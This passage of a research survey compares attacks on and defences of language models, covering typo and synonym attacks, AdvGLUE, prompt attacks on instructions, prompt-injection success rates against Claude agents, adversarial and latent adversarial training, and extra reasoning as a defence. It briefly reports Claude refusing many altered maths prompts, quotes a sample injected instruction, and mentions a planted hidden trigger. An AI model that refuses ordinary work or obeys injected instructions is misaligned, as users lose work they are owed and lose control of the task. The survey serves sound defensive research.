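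The training set was much larger, so people could not relabel it. Einolghozati and colleagues kept the original intent for each training paraphrase but had the model predict the slots again, because back-translation can move or remove the tagged words. Embedding shifts don't need this step because every word stays in place. The paraphrases' labels were noisy, but training on them still helped. In some runs, the researchers also penalised the model for giving a request and its paraphrase different scores. The table shows the share of requests that were entirely correct.

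| Training | Ordinary requests | Back-translated (average of three sets) | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.1% | 28.0% | 32.8% |
| Five undefended models combined | 88.2% | 29.8% | 35.4% |
| With Czech and Spanish paraphrases | 86.4% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| With paraphrases and the penalty | 83.6% | 44.1% | 32.6% |

Adding paraphrases to the training data improved results on back-translated requests and lowered the score on ordinary ones by less than a point. Einolghozati and colleagues report that some of the protection carried over to the noisy copies, which were made by a different kind of generator. But five undefended models combined did almost as well on those copies, so the evidence that the protection carried over is weak. The scores also don't show whether the defence protected intents and slots equally, because a request counts as correct only if its intent and all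 its slots are right.

### One code for a word and its typos

Jones and colleagues wanted a defence that someone could build once and place in front of any model. Their method, RobEn, rewrites each text so that a word and its likely typos come out the same. An attacker may make one edit inside every word, by adding, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbours, but may not touch the first or last letter. The defence works as follows:

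1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that could turn into the same typo. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut".
2. Sort the words into groups, merging linked words where this helps more than it harms.
3. Assign each typo to the group of the most frequent word it could have come from.
4. Replace every word in a text with the most frequent word in its group, or with a blank if it resembles nothing on the list.
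5. Train the model in the ordinary way on the rewritten texts.

The second step balances stability and fidelity. Stability means that a word and its typos receive as few different codes as possible, while fidelity means that different words keep different codes. If all words and typos shared one code, typos would have no effect, but the model would learn nothing.

Jones and colleagues measure the loss of fidelity by how far each word lies from the frequency-weighted average of its group, with every word starting equally far from every other. For two words with frequencies $a$ and $b$, the cost of merging them works out as

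$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Merging two words that each make up 1% of all text adds a penalty of 0.01, while merging one of them with a word a thousand times rarer adds only about 0.00002. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones, and the model loses accuracy mainly on sentences with rare words.

The permitted typos can turn "the movie was miserable" into more than 431 million versions. Rewriting the text leaves few distinct versions, and only one for 66% of the film reviews. Jones and colleagues could therefore check nearly every case and report the exact share of texts on which no permitted combination of typos causes an error. For the undefended model and a typo corrector, they had to use a limited search, which may overestimate robustness but cannot underestimate it.

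| Task | BERT: no typos | BERT: typos | Typo corrector: typos | RobEn: no typos | RobEn: worst-case typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8% | 8.7% | 53.2% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| News paraphrases (MRPC) | 87.7% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 91.3% | 17.4% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.6% | 0.7% | 23.0% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| Question and answer sentence (QNLI) | 88.6% | 0.7% | 32.3% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
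| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 71.1% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 59.2% | 49.8% |

RobEn used the same codes for all six tasks, and each model needed only ordinary training on the rewritten text. Accuracy on clean text fell by 4 to 16 points, with the largest drop on MNLI. On RTE, which has two labels in nearly equal numbers, a model that always gave the same answer would do about as well as RobEn does under attack.

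Jones and colleagues explain why no set of codes can suit every task equally. A program that only has to tell even numbers from odd ones can treat 2 and 6 as the same, but one that computes remainders after division by three can't. Jones and colleagues tested their codes only on classification. A tagger could use them too, since each word keeps its place, but the codes might replace a rare surname with a common word or a blank. A translation system would then have to recover the name from the original text.

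### Why typos suit a shared code better than synonyms

Jones and colleagues write that their framework extends easily to synonym swaps, although they did not test this. Grouping synonyms would be simple, but it would remove more useful information than grouping misspellings does. Replacing "Bostn" with "Boston" loses nothing because "Bostn" has no meaning of its own. But if "walking" and "strolling" shared a code, an inference model could not use the difference in meaning between them, and some labels depend on that difference.

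Chains of near-synonyms make this worse. If "quick" shares a group with "fast", and the embeddings place "fast" close to "slow", a method that merges every linked pair puts all three words in one group. A sentiment classifier could then no longer tell praise for quick service from a complaint about slow service. A defender could define the groups by hand for each task, but the same defence would then no longer work across tasks.

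Even a typo can change the meaning of a sentence. The rules allow "man" to become "men", which a reader might not recognise as a mistake and which could change the correct label of an inference pair. Such changes in meaning are exceptions among typos but common among synonyms.

Similarly, on a task it had not been trained on, Lv and colleagues' cleaning model stopped nearly all typo attacks but did little against word swaps.

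## What changes when one language model performs every task?

The defences described so far protect models trained for a single task. A general language model uses the same parameters to classify a review, translate it or answer a question about it, and the prompt determines which task it performs. An attacker can edit either part of the input $[P, x]$: the instruction $P$, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", or the material $x$, such as the sentence about Maria.

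A general model has no single set of safe edits to the material either, because the ground truth, $g(P, x)$, now depends on both the instruction and the material. For example, changing "Boston" to "Austin" is safe under one instruction but not under another.

Editing the instruction avoids some of this trouble, because the correct outputs for a whole dataset stay the same as long as a reader would still understand the instruction in the same way. For example, misspelling "review" in "Is this review positive or negative?" keeps the meaning, but replacing "negative" with "neutral" changes it.

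General models also have a weakness that classifiers lack, because they may follow instructions contained in the text they are asked to analyse. If a review ends with "Ignore the question and write a poem", a sentiment classifier can still only return a label, but a general model may write the poem. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

Using one language model for every task makes attacks easier to program, because every task takes in text and returns text. But someone still has to decide which answers are wrong for each task. The model may also resist attacks better on tasks that resemble its training data.

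### AdvGLUE: five tasks, one model for each

Before general models were common, researchers compared tasks by fine-tuning a model for each one. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks to build the AdvGLUE benchmark. They ran the automatic attacks against three models based on BERT and RoBERTa and kept the texts that misled all three with few changes. Five people then labelled each text, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least four chose the original label.

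The table shows the success rates of two attacks before and after this filtering. The edits used here from TextBugger are typos.

| Task | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | TextBugger: before | TextBugger: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 95.4% | 9.0% | 88.1% | 8.9% |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 75.7% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 10.0% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 61.5% | 1.6% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
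| Question and answer sentence (QNLI) | 67.0% | 2.9% | 82.5% | 5.9% |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 48.6% | 1.7% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

After filtering, TextFooler's success rate was more than five times as high on sentiment as on MNLI or question pairs. The share of typo attacks that passed the filter varied less between tasks. These results fit the earlier finding that synonym substitutions are riskier when the label depends on how two texts relate, though RTE is an exception.

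Wang and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the generated texts changed the meaning or also misled the annotators, but their own breakdown supports a lower figure. Between 60% and 80% of the texts were discarded because they failed to mislead the other models or changed too many words, and annotators rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest.

The choice of tasks also shows how much the attacks depended on the task. Wang and colleagues left out GLUE's grammar-judgement task because it had no well-defined automatic attack, and they did not add distracting text to question pairs because it could change whether the two questions mean the same thing.

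ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. Some of that drop occurred because AdvGLUE's filter selected texts that had already fooled similar models. The hardest task varied from model to model. On RTE, ELECTRA scored 23.0% and DeBERTa 79.0%, but on sentiment they were less than a point apart. FreeLB, a defence that runs unchanged on any task, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE from 45.4% to 62.2% but lowered it on MNLI from 50.8% to 31.6%.

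### Damaging the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked the instruction and left the material alone. Their benchmark first appeared as PromptBench, a name that now belongs to a software library for testing language models, *PromptBench* (2023). The attacker looks for an edit $\delta$ to the instruction that does the most damage over a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

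$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} L\big(f([P + \delta, x]), y\big)$$

A single altered instruction has to work on many inputs, much like a universal trigger. Zhu and colleagues adapted seven existing attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, and tested them on eight kinds of task.

Each drop in score was divided by the score before the attack so that tasks could be compared. A fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 and a fall in BLEU from 40 to 30 both count as 25%. Equal percentage drops are not necessarily equally serious, because a translation with a lower BLEU score may still be correct.

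In Zhu and colleagues' averages, TextFooler reduced performance by 35% on sentiment but only 15% and 27% on the two translation datasets. These averages cover different models, so the lower figures may not mean that translation is safer. Vicuna and Llama 2 were the two most fragile models on the other tasks, but the researchers did not attack them on translation, reading comprehension or mathematics because their outputs on those tasks were meaningless. The table shows the average performance loss over all seven attacks for four of the models.

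| Task | Flan-T5 | UL2 | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 4% | 3% | 17% | 83% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 8% | 6% | 13% | 67% |
| Question and answer sentence (QNLI) | 33% | 5% | 25% | 87% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD V2) | 5% | 10% | 22% | not tested |
| Translation (IWSLT) | 14% | 15% | 17% | not tested |
| Mathematics | 24% | 21% | 33% | not tested |

Under attack, Flan-T5 and UL2 lost a larger share of their performance on translation than on sentiment analysis, while ChatGPT lost the same share on both. Mathematics was among the most vulnerable tasks for all three models.

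Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average performance loss from about 33% to 21%. The examples probably show the model what to do even when the instruction is damaged. GPT-4's performance fell by only 8%, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT, so an attack aimed at GPT-4 might have done more harm.

### TF-Attack: faster, but built for classification

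Attacks such as BERT-Attack query the victim again for every word, which is slow when the victim is a large language model. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses ChatGPT to sort the words of a text into five levels of importance, then replaces words on the same level in parallel. On long film reviews, this cut the average time to attack a Llama 2 model from 1,126 to 123 seconds per text.

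TF-Attack's altered texts also transferred better between models than BERT-Attack's. When prepared against Llama, BERT-Attack's texts misled five other models about 21% of the time on average, compared with about 51% for TF-Attack's. Some of the gain may come from additions such as typos and random user names, which TF-Attack mixes in to improve transfer.

CEMA used the same altered text to disrupt both the labels and the translations produced by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Li and colleagues, however, tested TF-Attack only on classification, including natural language inference, and fine-tuned a separate Llama model for each task. In all the prompts they list, ChatGPT has to judge how much each word affects the sentiment or emotion of a text, which is a poor guide to the words that identify a news topic. Training on the altered texts cut the attack's success rate from 89.7% to 68.6% on short film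 reviews, but only from 77.1% to 75.3% on news, where accuracy on unaltered texts fell by ten points.

### Typos in newer models

Newer general models still make more mistakes when their prompts contain typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typo in each of a tenth of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. They tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model that now has successors, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and with it set to high. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

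| Benchmark | Wrong key: no reasoning | Wrong key: reasoning | Swapped letters: no reasoning | Swapped letters: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |

Neighbouring-key typos lowered scores by an average of 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but on PIQA reasoning reduced the damage. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of the differences.

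They also describe word problems as the most vulnerable task for every leading model they tested, and BoolQ as the most robust, but their figures only partly support this. With swapped letters, word problems did suffer most, but each model lost less on at least one other task than on BoolQ. With neighbouring-key typos, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost least on word problems.

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the failures on word problems to damaged numbers. But if a swap turns 48 into 84, the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the new problem correctly will be marked wrong. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be correct answers to altered problems.

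Typos break words into unfamiliar pieces, which draw attention away from useful parts of the prompt. This happens on every task, but the consequences differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the broken pieces drew less attention on word problems than on BoolQ, but swapping letters lowered the model's score by 28 points on word problems and only 8 on BoolQ. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model can recover the lost information from the rest of the prompt. A BoolQ passage may repeat a fact, but a word problem often gives each number only once.

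*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) checked more carefully that its edits preserved the answer. Of the altered questions the team had judged, 99.8% still contained all the crucial information. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level edit, such as a typo or an extra space, lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Stray characters before and after the prompt lowered Llama's score by 21.6 points, but those of the two commercial models by less than two. The commercial models were therefore much better than Llama at ignoring clutter around a question, but not much better at reading damaged words.

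Reasoning had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5 in these tests. It reduced the average loss caused by three word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in a model's results into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V_{\text{item}}$ is the part of the variance due to differences in question difficulty, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the part due to different wordings of the same question. Suppose a model is given two questions, each in four wordings, and answers the first correctly in all four but the second in only two. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125, or two thirds, from the wordings.

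Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. On the other four benchmarks, most of the variance came from the difficulty of the questions. A large share for wording doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, there is little variance, and a few answers that change with the wording can account for most of it. All six benchmarks ask for the letter of an answer, so they test only one kind of output, although they cover several subjects.

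*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports more encouraging results on competition mathematics. Leading models mostly kept their accuracy across 13 ways of rearranging or disguising a problem's text, while open models lost up to 54% on average. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused many of the altered prompts. Whoever defines the goal function must again decide whether a refusal counts as an error.

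These three studies used random or fixed edits, so an attacker who searches for the most harmful edit could do more damage.

### Prompt injection in coding, browsing and computer use

Anthropic publishes a system card describing the tests of each new Claude model. The cards report resistance to prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browsing, and the same model's results can differ greatly between them. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

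The last figures also show how uneven the weakness was. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{15} \approx 0.95$$

If every case were equally easy to attack, success would be almost certain after 200 attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6%, so some cases must have been far harder to attack than others. An average for one setting can hide this variation, just as an average over all settings can hide the difference between coding and computer use.

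Later models resisted prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that in its tests of agents, the largest safety gains of Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection, in all three settings. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

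These gains could come from a defence that transfers between settings, or from separate training and safeguards for each setting. A developer could distinguish the two by training a model against injections in code alone and then testing it on web pages.

### Larger models and adversarial training

Larger models resist attacks better on some tasks but not on others. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, for several classification tasks, then attacked them by appending ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to the input. On film reviews, the attack misled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths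 of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

Adversarial training helped more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to make 200 new altered texts, then trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from altered texts and ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds for the same protection, but more computation in total.

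The protection depended on where the attacker put the added tokens. In tests on spam, Howe and colleagues trained the models with the tokens at the end. When they moved the tokens to 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones kept much less. When the tokens came first, no model was reliably protected, although this test used only one training run. Wang and Bansal had found that position mattered in a similar way in question answering.

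Each of these classifiers had its own adversarial training, so the experiments show that the procedure works on several tasks, but not whether training a general model against attacks on spam detection would also protect it when it classifies film reviews.

### Perturbing a model's activations

FreeLB and ALUM shift a model's input embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, shift the activations, the numbers that the model computes at a later layer. They hope that deeper layers represent concepts more directly, so that a small shift there can imitate failures that no known text triggers.

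Let $f$ be the part of the model before the chosen layer and $g$ the part after it. (Here $g$ does not stand for the ground truth.) Training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both parts. As with shifted embeddings, the same code can run on any task, but nobody can check that the label $y_i$ is still correct.

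The benefit of shifting activations varied greatly between tasks. Casper and colleagues measured how much each method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. For image classification, shifting activations brought a 68% greater improvement than shifting the input. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage over shifting embeddings was only 1.1%. They tested this classifier on misleading texts written by people, which are a realistic kind of attack.

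They also report an overall benefit on text generation, but under some settings both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in it.

A defender has to choose which layer to perturb. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and picked one that performed well both on ordinary inputs and under attack. In the text classifier, this was the third of 24 layers. A defender who doesn't yet know the attack has less to guide that choice, and the best layer may change with the model or the task.

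### More computation before answering

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that needs no adversarial training for any of the tasks. They let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation for reasoning before they answered.

In the mathematical tests, a prompt contained a problem and a marked section that the model had been told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that section without changing the correct answer $y$, just as a distractor in AddSent leaves the answer unchanged. The attacker tried to make the model output 42, $y + 1$ or $7y$. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

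At very low levels of computation, more reasoning sometimes initially helped the attacker, because the model needed enough computation to follow the attacker's pattern. To output seven times the correct answer, for example, it had to solve the problem and then multiply. The measure of success is also narrow, since an attack that aims for 42 counts as a failure if the model gives some other wrong answer.

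The defence helped on tasks with quite different outputs:

| Task | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication and harder mathematics | success usually fell towards zero |
| Following clearly stated rules | success fell |
| Answering from a web page with injected instructions | success fell to zero in most settings |
| Classifying altered images | accuracy generally rose, on unaltered images too |
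| Requests that may break a content policy | mixed, with little benefit where the policy was ambiguous |

The last row shows where the task still matters. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must separate instructions from other material, a clear specification of the right behaviour must exist, the model must have learned that specification or find it in the prompt, and the model must apply it correctly to unusual cases. More computation helps with the fourth condition but can't supply a missing specification, so someone still has to define a correct output for each task, as with any other goal function.

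This may also explain why reasoning helped so little against typos. In Zaremba and colleagues' mathematical tests, the problem was intact and the model had been told which text to ignore, so further reasoning could help it apply that rule. If a typo has destroyed the only mention of a number, further reasoning cannot recover it. But the studies used different models, and GPT-5.4 lost accuracy even on questions where a reader could easily have recovered the damaged words, so this is at most part of the explanation.

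Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more computation at inference time can also make smaller open models more robust. However, robustness consistently fell with more computation when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible. A developer who adds computation as a defence therefore has to consider who can access those steps.

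*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It proposes that the benefit is greater when the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble the model's training data, and that even light fine-tuning on attacked data can increase the benefit. If so, one model may not need a separate defence for each task when it answers, but its developers still need suitable attacked examples to train it.
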